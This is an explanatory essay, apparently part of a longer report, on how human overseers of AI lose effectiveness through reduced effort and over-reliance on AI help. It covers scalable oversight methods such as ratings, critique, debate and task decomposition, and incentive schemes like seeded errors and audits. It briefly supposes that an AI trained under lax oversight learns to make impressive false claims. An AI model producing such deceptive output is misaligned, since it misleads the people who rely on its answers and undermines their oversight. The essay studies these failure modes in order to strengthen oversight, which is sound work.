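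Even if the AI is better than the reviewer at judging papers, a reviewer who secretly uses it adds little, because the conference can run a good AI itself. Biswas and colleagues found that their system detected weaknesses in papers much better than a simple AI-generated review did, and a hurried reviewer with a chatbot is more likely to produce the simple kind. The conference also loses the human opinion it asked for.

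Suppose a hurried reviewer finds 40 percent of a paper's serious flaws, while an AI finds 60 percent and always finds the same ones. If the flaws each finds are unrelated to those the others find, two reviewers working without the AI would together find 64 percent, and one reviewer plus the AI would find 76 percent. If both reviewers secretly copied the AI, they would find only 60 percent, less than they would have found without it.

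The case for AI judgments therefore depends on what they add to the other judgments, as well as on how good each one is. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) supports using both AI and human judgments, but giving people a smaller role. It reports that AI models labeled data better with instructions they had revised using a little expert input on difficult cases than with instructions experts had written by hand.

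Researchers could settle the question for peer review by inserting known flaws into papers and randomly assigning each paper to hurried human reviewers, an openly labeled AI, or both. They would count the known flaws and the false criticisms reported in each group's reviews, and check whether different reviewers missed the same flaws. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, is running a randomized experiment in 2026 that compares unassisted reviews with two types of AI-assisted review and logs every exchange with the AI. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing which type they are reading, but their ratings may favor longer reviews, and the published design does not include planted flaws.

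## What reduced effort does to scalable oversight

Scalable oversight gives the judge AI help by design, so a judge who adds nothing to that help may go unnoticed and breaks no rule, unlike a peer reviewer who secretly submits an AI's verdict to a conference. The main designs are human ratings used for training, AI critique, debate between AIs, and breaking a task into parts. Each requires different work from the judge, and the harm depends on which part of that work the judge skips.

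### Ratings used for training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an AI's answers, and developers train the AI to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. The raters have to read each answer closely enough to notice what is wrong with it. If an AI assistant suggests a verdict, they can finish fastest by submitting the suggestion.

Suppose judges check only 30 percent of the answers themselves and submit the assistant's verdict on the rest. Judges who check and the assistant each approve 80 percent of sound answers. The other answers contain an impressive but false claim. Judges who check notice that it is false half the time, and the assistant never does. Whoever decides always rejects the answer if they notice, and approves it 95 percent of the time if they don't.

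| What judges do | Sound answers approved | Answers with a false claim approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every answer | 80% | 48% |
| Check 30% and toss a coin for the rest | 59% | 49% |
| Check 30% and copy the assistant on the rest | 80% | 81% |

When judges toss a coin instead of checking an answer, the training signal weakens, but sound answers still win approval more often, so training still pushes the AI in the right direction. When judges copy the assistant instead, the AI learns to make false claims. With these figures, judges would have to check about 32 percent of the answers to prevent this. If false claims are rare at first, they will hardly affect the judges' average accuracy, so the developers may not notice the problem until training has made such claims common.

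### Critique

A judge who works with a critic has to decide which of its criticisms are valid. The judge should also keep looking for flaws the critic missed, but this task is easier to neglect.

Suppose an AI's answers contain 100 flaws. A judge working alone finds 50 of them and a critic finds 80. Ten of the flaws are of a type the critic never finds, perhaps because it lacks some knowledge the judge has. Assume the judge is equally likely to find any flaw, whether or not the critic found it.

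| Who looks for flaws | Ordinary flaws found (of 90) | Flaws the critic never sees (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Critic, and judge searching independently | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Critic, and judge checking only its criticisms | at most 80 | almost none | about 80 at most |

The judge who only checks criticisms still does much better overall than a judge without a critic, so an employer who looks only at the total will see an improvement. But the judge now catches almost none of the flaws the critic misses, down from 50 percent.

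The example also shows why a judge might stop searching. Without the critic, a full search found 50 flaws, but the same effort now adds only ten to those the critic found. Stopping may be reasonable for the judge, as in Dell'Acqua's model, but nobody else will catch those ten flaws, and five of them are of the type the critic never finds.

The loss may be less complete in practice, since the readers in Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment still found some of the cancers that the AI missed. The example also assumes that the flaws the critic misses are no harder for the judge to find than the rest. If they are harder, an independent search would find fewer than ten additional flaws.

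OpenAI's CriticGPT, a critic for computer code introduced in 2024, was used in an early test of critique with people. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. This result would be expected if people mostly checked its criticisms, but it could also occur if they found additional bugs and rejected some valid criticisms.

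More recent evidence comes from AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one AI answered code and logic problems, another criticized the answers, and a weaker AI judged them. The criticism helped if the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong answers and the judge treated the criticisms as claims to verify. In two pairings of models where it did not help, the judge's verification rate fell by tens of percentage points once a critic took part. Boredom and fatigue cannot explain this drop in an AI, so a critic may cause a judge to check less even when the judge is not bored or tired. It is uncertain whether people react the same way.

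Letting the two AIs reply to each other made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. If this holds for human judges, they could get nearly the same help with much less reading.

### Which kinds of help made people follow wrong verdicts

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran the most detailed experiments on how AI help affects human judges. Raters recruited on Prolific decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right for 87.7 percent of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters.

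The researchers then looked at the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower. Its verdicts were right for only 60.5 percent of these, so people had room to improve on them. Separate groups of raters received different parts of the AI's output, and the table shows how often they were right. The 45 percent figure is calculated from the paper's other results.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
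|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, and the small overall gain could be due to chance. Search results and quotes were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, and they did not make raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasons also caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone caused a smaller drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong, which could be due to chance.

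Rushing does not explain this over-reliance, because every form of help increased the time raters spent on a sentence. Jain and colleagues gave their raters text to read, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers saw an AI's assessment as a single number and spent less time. The AI's case may have persuaded some of Jain and colleagues' raters, and others may have read it when they would otherwise have searched for evidence. Time per sentence does not distinguish between these explanations.

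The raters also had little reason to rush. They earned an hourly wage, could work for one to three hours in this round, and were told to put quality before quantity. They completed about 14 sentences an hour, or one every four minutes.

In a further test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80 percent of the time. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong from 61 to 67 percent. But it did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. This fits the idea that persuasion caused some of the over-reliance, and more effort may not correct that.

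The best form of help changed as the raters gained experience. In a later round, raters without help correctly judged 74 percent of the uncertain sentences, up from 67 percent, and the search results and quotes no longer made a clear difference. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced accuracy to 70 percent. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters could therefore choose a form of help that makes experienced raters less accurate.

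### Debate

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Supporters say this reduces the effort needed to reach a sound verdict, because each AI can show the judge exactly where the other's argument fails.

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. The opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds the disagreement is about a single step, and the judge needs to check only that one. This works only if the opponent can find the error and the judge can assess a step without understanding the rest.

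Debate should also give the judge more reason to check. A judge who accepts the answers of a single AI that is usually right will usually be right too, but one who chooses between two equally persuasive AIs without reading their arguments will be right only half the time. Debate therefore raises the chance that an unchecked answer is wrong. It also lowers the effort of checking, and under the earlier rule both changes make a check more worthwhile.

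The drawback is that the verdict then depends on very little human work. A judge who skips the one disputed step has checked nothing, and may choose the AI that sounds more confident.

#### Experiments with human judges

Early results on debate were mixed. In 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

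One form of help that Jain and colleagues tested was a simple debate, which showed raters one AI argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Raters were right 64.9 percent of the time with the debate and 67.3 percent without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The debate did not cause over-reliance, but it also did not help when the AI's usual verdict was right. It was twice as long as the next longest form of help, and they suspect that raters stopped paying attention to it. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

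In a newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts to judge one case each. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety concerns about mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate in three turns of at most 100 words each, a limit meant to hold the judges' attention. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

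Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser who argued for one side, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41 percent to 57.6 percent after the debates, but guessing the second time would have raised it to 50 percent. With about 100 judges in each of the five experiments, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. Other results suggest that the judges did learn from the debates. Those who felt very confident afterward were more often right, and when a weighted vote combined the answers of several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

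### Breaking a task into parts

Another approach is to divide a question that is too hard to judge into smaller ones that a person can answer. The judge has to assess each part and decide whether the parts together answer the original question.

Suppose an answer depends on ten parts, and the AI gets each part right 98 percent of the time. All ten will be right in only 82 percent of answers, so nearly one answer in five will be wrong. But a judge who checks one part at a time will see an error in only one of every 50 parts. If each part takes a tenth of the effort of checking the whole answer, the judge will encounter about as many errors for the same effort. However, people miss more errors when errors are rare, as experiments on visual search have shown, so dividing the work may lead the judge to miss more of them even though each check is easier.

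Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this approach in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on AI safety tasks, such as recognizing AI deception or spotting an unsafe plan. Google's Gemini split each task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. In a separate condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The advertised pay was $15 for a session of about an hour.

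Shi and colleagues combined the answers of three raters for each item and looked at how often the result was right.

| Help | All items | Items the AI got wrong, without help | Items the AI got wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Parts prepared by Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The overall averages barely changed from the 62.5 percent of items that raters got right without help. But raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. They were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all items without help, and on about 7 percent with Sonnet's suggestions. In one set of tasks, they also caught 90 percent of the unsafe plans without help, but 85 percent with Gemini's parts and 81 percent with Sonnet's suggestions.

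Offering alternatives did not keep the raters independent, even though they could not see which answer Sonnet preferred. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on the deception tasks and 16 percent on a set of tasks about values.

Splitting up the task also left raters with little to do. In a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96 percent of the parts, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it had answered every part. Raters therefore mostly reviewed finished answers, although the method was supposed to direct their effort to the uncertain parts.

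Shi and colleagues recorded how long raters took, and again reduced time does not seem to be the explanation. Raters took substantially longer with some forms of help, without consistently becoming more accurate. However, Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters could have contributed to the results. The assistants also had no web search, while the AIs used for comparison had it on two of the eight sets of tasks. This probably contributed to a drop of 26 percentage points on one set of factual questions when raters saw Sonnet's suggestions.

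### Whether AI judges could replace people

If human judges get tired or start copying an AI, developers could use AI judges instead. AI judges can read every answer equally thoroughly, and they are more accurate on some questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged debates about COVID-19 were right 70.1 percent of the time, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent.

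AI judges also did much better than people on Carro and colleagues' questions. Human judges were right 58 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 85 percent of the time before reading a debate and 90 percent afterward. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 percent to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen topics that most people know little about, but the AIs may have learned the answers in training. Their results may therefore not carry over to the questions scalable oversight is meant for, where the judge does not know the answer.

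Constant attention does not help an AI judge catch errors it cannot recognize. In the training example, an AI judge with the same blind spot as the assistant would approve 95 percent of the answers with a false claim and 80 percent of the sound ones. Training would then favor false claims more strongly than it did when people checked 30 percent of the answers.

People can add more to an AI's judgments than a second AI does, because their errors are different from the AI's. Shi and colleagues found that if someone could always choose the right answer when at least one judge had it, a group of people paired with an AI would be right on 78 to 79 percent of items, compared with 75 percent for Sonnet paired with Gemini. Nobody can choose that well in practice. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse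 than using the better of the two sources alone. Jain and colleagues had more success with their fact-checking task. They used the AI's answer when its confidence was high and otherwise took a majority vote of people who had search results and quotes, which raised accuracy from 87.7 to 91.3 percent.

#### Judging research proposals

AI judges are much weaker on questions where nobody can look up the answer, such as which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each batch of 15 proposals, the researchers worked alone for 90 minutes, then spent an hour discussing their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

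The final test contains 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and no other model was clearly better than guessing.

The models had some identifiable weaknesses. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although both the models and the researchers were instructed not to focus on this.

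The 77 percent figure for humans measures agreement between researchers, and the research they prefer may still fail. It also applies only to pairs with a clear favorite. Over a broader set of comparisons, researchers agreed just 53 percent of the time before discussion and 49 percent after it. Discussion seemed to help only when a researcher was strongly confident, in which case agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent.

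The researchers might have done better with more time. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that they had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models also had too few resources. An experiment that gave some researchers an hour per proposal could show how much of their disagreement came from hurried reading.

Experts who rely on an AI to choose between proposals would lose much of the value of their own judgment. If experts judged 30 percent of the pairs in Baig and colleagues' test themselves and copied Fable 5 on the rest, they would agree with the preferred answers about 65 percent of the time, down from 77 percent. If they instead copied a model that does no better than guessing, agreement would fall to about 58 percent.

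## Paying and auditing overseers so that they keep checking

An employer who wants overseers to judge items for themselves can pay them for the errors they catch, penalize them for the errors they miss, or hold them accountable for their decisions. Each of these increases what an overseer personally gains from checking. As in the earlier models, a self-interested overseer will check only if that gain exceeds the effort.

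### How large a bonus or fine has to be

Suppose a check costs $4 of an overseer's time, 2 percent of the AI's items are wrong, and a check finds 80 percent of the errors. On average, 1.6 checks in 100 will find an error. A bonus for each error found must therefore exceed $250 ($4 divided by 0.016) to make checking worth the overseer's time.

An employer can pay a smaller bonus by adding seeded errors. If the employer adds about nine to every 100 real items, 10 percent of all items will be wrong, and a bonus of just over $50 is enough. The expected payment per item is still $4, because it has to cover the same effort, but the overseer earns it in eight small bonuses per 100 items instead of one or two large ones. The employer also pays for the time spent on the seeded items, which adds about 9 percent to the total.

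Suppose instead that an auditor rechecks 5 percent of the items and finds every remaining error in them, and the employer fines the overseer for each one. Skipping a check then raises the chance of a fine by only 0.08 percentage points (2 percent times 80 percent times 5 percent), so the fine must exceed $5,000 to make checking worthwhile for the overseer. If the auditor finds only 80 percent of the errors, the fine must exceed $6,250.

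| Arrangement | Smallest effective bonus or fine | How often it applies to an overseer who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus per error found, 2% of items wrong | $250 | 16 times in 1,000 items |
| Bonus per error found, seeded so that 10% are wrong | $50 | 80 times in 1,000 items |
| Fine per missed error, 5% of items audited | $5,000 | Once in 5,000 items |

The fine is the hardest to defend in practice. An overseer who checks everything will still miss one error in five and will occasionally pay $5,000 for an honest mistake. An overseer who never checks will pay the fine only once in every 1,000 items, so they may go a long time without hearing from an auditor.

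Another advantage of seeded errors over audits is that the employer already knows the right answer. If overseers cannot tell seeded errors from real ones, a bonus of about $61 paid only for catching the seeded ones would also be enough, and nobody would have to check which real items were wrong. This bonus stays the same as the AI improves, whereas a bonus for real errors alone would have to rise to $2,500 if the AI's error rate fell to 0.2 percent.

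It also matters that these bonuses reward errors found rather than correct answers. Paying $250 for every correct final answer would give the overseer the same reason to check, but it would cost the employer about $249 per item because almost all the answers are correct anyway. This is the problem behind Yin and colleagues' proof that pay for correct answers must rise as the AI improves.

#### Penalizing false alarms

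A bonus for errors found gives overseers a reason to reject everything. In the seeded example, someone who flags every item without reading it earns $50 on the 10 percent that contain errors, an average of $5 per item. The employer therefore has to charge for false alarms. Since nine items in ten are correct, the charge must exceed a ninth of the bonus, about $5.56, to make flagging everything unprofitable.

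The penalty also determines how suspicious an overseer must be before flagging an item. If the bonus is B and the penalty is P, flagging pays when the chance that the item is wrong exceeds P/(B + P). With a $50 bonus and a $6 penalty, it pays to flag anything more than 11 percent likely to be wrong. If the penalty were also $50, it would pay to flag only items that are more likely wrong than right. An employer who thinks a missed error is much worse than a false alarm should therefore keep the penalty small, but large enough to deter people from flagging items they have not read.

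Even a small penalty takes some money from careful overseers too. An overseer who checks every item but wrongly flags 3 percent of the correct ones would lose about 16 cents per item, so the bonus would have to rise to about $52.

#### Making seeded errors look real

Seeded errors that are easy to recognize don't keep overseers checking. Suppose an overseer can spot them all in a quick look that takes 50 cents' worth of time. With the $50 bonus, the overseer earns $4.08 per item from these looks. Completing the check would take another $3.50 worth of time and bring in only 73 cents more, from the real errors. The overseer will therefore stop after the quick look, and the employer will see a perfect record on the seeded errors while four fifths or more of the real errors could be getting through.

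### Seeded threats at airport checkpoints

Airport security has used seeded errors for more than two decades. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of passengers' bags, and the screener learns immediately whether a flagged item was one of them. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing it, officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

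*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed data, covering about 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9 percent of the images. European rules require more training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their results.

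Buser and colleagues checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 percent of these items. A screener whose score on the seeded images was one standard deviation higher had about 46 percent higher odds of finding the smuggled item. However, both tests count only hits, so a screener who flags bags readily will do well on both, even if they are no better than others at telling a dangerous bag from a harmless one.

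Buser and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no usable data on false alarms. The system recorded only how many other images screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke a different rule, such as the limit on liquids. So airports that pay screeners for a high score may not be penalizing them for false alarms.

The study also shows the risk of judging individuals on too few seeded errors. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. Test designers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for a person. Screeners needed an average of 481 seeded images in half a year to reach 0.9, but they saw only 345. If the images were hard enough that screeners missed at least a tenth of them, about 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is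 adequate for comparing groups.

If overseers of AI differed from one another as much as these screeners did, each would have to review about 5,900 items at the seeding rate in the earlier example before their score was reliable enough to base their pay on.

The screeners' detection rate rose over the four years, perhaps because they improved or because they came to recognize the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. A screener who saw the average number of images each year would have seen about 2,760 over the four years, so many must have been repeats.

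Screeners can also recognize some projected images as fake because they look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34 percent had a visual flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They found these problems in 8 percent of the threats projected onto bags and 65 percent of those projected onto loose items in trays. Errors seeded in AI output will probably vary in realism too. For example, a number changed in a report may contradict the next paragraph in a way the AI's own mistakes would not.

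Screeners who only ever encounter seeded threats may also miss real ones. Buser and colleagues note that a screener who flags a bag and learns that it contains no projected image may wrongly conclude that it is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

The airport had no comparable checkpoints without seeded images, so its results don't show that the images make screeners find more real threats. The evidence for that comes mainly from laboratory experiments, in which inserting known targets made people less likely to miss rare ones.

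### Accountability and pay in experiments

Employers can also hold people accountable for their decisions without tying pay to each error. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students on simulated flights accountable for different parts of their work. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In a smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were accountable for their performance.

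In *Automation bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots of highly automated aircraft accountable did not significantly affect their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Instructions from a researcher probably add little because professionals bring their own sense of accountability to the job. But the researchers had not originally planned to compare pilots by how accountable they felt, and those who felt accountable may simply be more careful people.

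In one recent experiment, having money at stake made people override AI advice more often, but the bonuses that Beck and colleagues and Jain and colleagues offered in other experiments did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice. Those bonuses rewarded overall accuracy rather than the errors people caught, so the experiments don't test the kind of bonus calculated above.

Auditing how much people rely on the AI, instead of how accurate they are, may backfire. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2025 experiment in which workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. An employer who tracks how often overseers agree with the AI may similarly push them to reject correct answers in order to look independent.

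### Umpires whose calls a machine can overturn

Almog and colleagues studied tennis, where a machine checks the officials' calls. In 2006, professional tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, decides each challenge in front of the crowd. The challenges therefore serve as an audit, with public embarrassment as the penalty for a wrong call. Officials make their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's assessment, so they have no advice to rely on too much.

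Hawk-Eye recorded matches at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so Almog and colleagues could compare officials' first calls in 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them. Before challenges, officials wrongly called "in" about 25 percent of the balls that landed up to 20 millimeters out. This rate rose by 8.6 percentage points once players could challenge. For balls that landed up to 20 millimeters in, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points.

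The officials had shifted toward calling close balls in, probably because a wrong "out" call causes them more trouble than a wrong "in" call. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the challenger normally wins the point. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too. A wish to avoid being overruled explains the shift less well, because challenges corrected 34 percent of wrong "in" calls and only 22 percent of wrong "out" calls.

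Officials did not clearly become more accurate overall. Among balls within 100 millimeters of the line, mistakes fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. They did not become less accurate either, even though having Hawk-Eye there to correct them might have led them to take less care. The tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and when Almog and colleagues compared only events that took place both with and without challenges, the shift toward "in" was smaller and no longer statistically significant. But after Hawk-Eye overturned a call, officials became less likely to make the same type of mistake later in the match, and the change was larger after a wrong "out" call.

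Whether the shift does harm depends on which mistake is worse. Almog and colleagues calculate that if both mistakes are equally bad and correcting them is free, the officials' change in behavior makes the review system about 32 percent more valuable. The change makes the system less valuable if an uncorrected wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected wrong "out" call. An employer who audits overseers of AI should expect a similar shift. If overseers get into trouble for missed errors but never for false alarms, they will flag more, so a fall in missed errors will not show that they are checking more carefully.

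In 2026, Major League Baseball began to let players challenge an umpire's call on whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, the area in which a pitch counts against the batter. An automated system decides the challenge. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that players made 8,447 challenges in the first 1,974 games, and the system overturned 54 percent of the challenged calls. The boundary that umpires applied moved closer to the system's by more than the trend of earlier seasons would predict, but their consistency in applying it mostly followed the existing trend. In signal detection terms, the umpires seem to have changed their threshold more than their sensitivity.

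The league introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time, so the challenges may not have caused the whole shift. After an overturned call, umpires adjusted their next decisions near that part of the boundary, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. If overseers of AI respond similarly, an occasional audit will keep them alert only briefly.

### When payment or monitoring weakens motivation

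The calculations so far assume that money is overseers' only reason to check. Many professionals check because they think it is part of doing the job well, and payment or monitoring can weaken that motive.

The psychologist Edward Deci reported the classic example in 1971. Students worked on an interesting puzzle in three sessions, and one group earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved in the second session. In the third session, without payment, this group spent less of their free time on the puzzles than they had in the first, while the unpaid students showed no similar drop. The experiment had only 24 participants, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Deci also found that praise, unlike money, tended to increase students' interest.

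Gneezy and Rustichini showed in 2000 that a small payment can be worse than none. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those who received only a fixed fee answered about 28 correctly. Adding a few cents per correct answer lowered the average to 23, while adding 10 or 30 times as much raised it to about 34. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Israeli day-care centers began to fine parents who picked up their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt obliged to arrive on time, but came to see the fine as a price they could pay to be late.

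A modest bonus could have this effect in the earlier example. Suppose an overseer takes enough pride in careful work to value each check at $6, so they check every item even though each check takes $4 of effort. A bonus of $50 per error found, with no seeded errors added, raises the value of each check by 80 cents. But if the bonus also halves the value of the overseer's pride, to $3, a check is worth only $3.80 to them, and they stop checking. The bonus would have to exceed $62.50 just to restore the checking they did without it.

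Payments and audits are most likely to reduce motivation in professionals who already check carefully for their own reasons and who see these measures as a sign of distrust. Someone who had stopped checking has less motivation to lose. Deci's puzzles were fun, whereas approving hundreds of nearly perfect AI outputs probably isn't, so the motive at risk is a sense of duty more than enjoyment. The day-care experiment comes closer to testing a sense of duty, but parents paying a small fine are still a poor model for a radiologist whose patient may die.

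Evidence from workplaces suggests that people respond differently to monitoring. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) cites an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval in which monitoring reduced effort once it exceeded a certain level. It also cites a field experiment at call centers by Nagin and colleagues, in which some employees cheated more when the company appeared to audit less. A substantial share did not respond to the audit rate, presumably because they were honest anyway. For those employees, stricter audits have little benefit and may do harm.

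An employer can reduce the risk by using seeded errors mainly to give feedback. Overseers who learn privately that they missed three of the last 40 seeded errors get useful information, much as Deci's students did from praise, and the result need not affect their pay. The evidence from tennis officials is also mildly reassuring, since public correction did not make them less accurate, although nobody measured their motivation.

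#### When the auditor is an AI

Auditing is expensive, so it is tempting to have an AI do it. Almog, Lippman and Martin paid $11.67 to have ChatGPT grade every caption in their experiment. Grading the same captions took three graduate students an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480.

The 208 participants, recruited online, each wrote captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. They earned $8 plus a dollar for every caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its picture. The researchers randomly told them that either ChatGPT or a human with a college degree would grade their captions, then had both kinds of grader score all the captions.

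| Measure | ChatGPT as grader | Human as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Score from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Score from human graders (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who expected an AI grader wrote more in less time. The human graders scored these people's captions slightly higher, but the graders strongly favored long captions. Among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave lower scores to people who expected an AI grader, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation.

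So the claim that quality fell depends on adjusting for length. The adjustment corrects an error if graders mistake length for effort, but it removes a real benefit if longer captions are better because they contain more detail. The table's simple comparisons also appear to treat each person's 20 captions as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The length-adjusted estimates allow for this.

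The pasted text matters more for auditing. Participants with an AI grader pasted text about twice as often, which the researchers take as a sign of outside help, including from chatbots. Pasting did not explain most of the difference in quality, but it suggests that overseers who know only an AI will check their work may be more willing to let another AI do it. Participants also said they would be happier about a high score from a human, so a human auditor may offer a reward that an AI can't.

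The captioners wrote their own text in a short online task, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about experts who check AI output. An employer could get direct evidence by telling some overseers that a colleague will review a sample of their decisions and others that an AI will, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

### Responsibility without a real choice

Employers and regulators often put a person in charge of an AI so that somebody is responsible for the outcome. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether overseers still feel responsible when an AI restricts what they can do. They showed 274 laypeople videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times, and each time the participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. A simulated AI left some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. Every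 participant could also reject all the options. In the last round, every available action led to a crash.

Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Almost nobody rejected all the options, even though participants with one option had no other way to disagree with the AI. An interface that offers only "approve" and "reject" may therefore leave overseers feeling that the decision is not theirs, especially if rejecting an output doesn't solve the problem.

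Restricting people's choices also made them more accurate, but only when a single option remained. In this experiment, people performed best when they had the least to do and felt the least responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues question whether a human overseer is worth having in such a case. They also warn designers against adding a second option just to make the overseer feel responsible.

The participants had no real drone to protect, and the researchers measured how responsible they felt but did not measure whether feeling responsible made them check more. The pilots who felt accountable checked more often, which is weak evidence that a sense of responsibility increases checking.

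#### Professional liability

For doctors and other professionals, liability can act as the fine for a missed error. In the earlier example, checking is worthwhile for the overseer if a missed error would cost them more than $250 on average. A personal loss of $100,000 would be enough if it followed more than one in 400 missed errors. But many professionals have insurance or an employer that pays most of a claim.

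A court could treat a skipped check as negligence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), an ethics article, argues that people are plausibly negligent if they follow a system without consulting contrary evidence they could easily have found. It distinguishes them from people who know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. By that standard, a radiologist who never opened the images would be at fault, while one who looked at them and was persuaded by the AI would be harder to judge.

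Liability can also discourage overseers from overruling the AI. Some radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment felt legally compelled to follow up on anything the AI had marked. If a doctor expects to lose three times as much from overruling a correct AI as from following a wrong one, the formula for false alarms implies that they will overrule it only when they are more than 75 percent sure it is wrong. More liability would not change this threshold unless it changed the ratio between the two losses.

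#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

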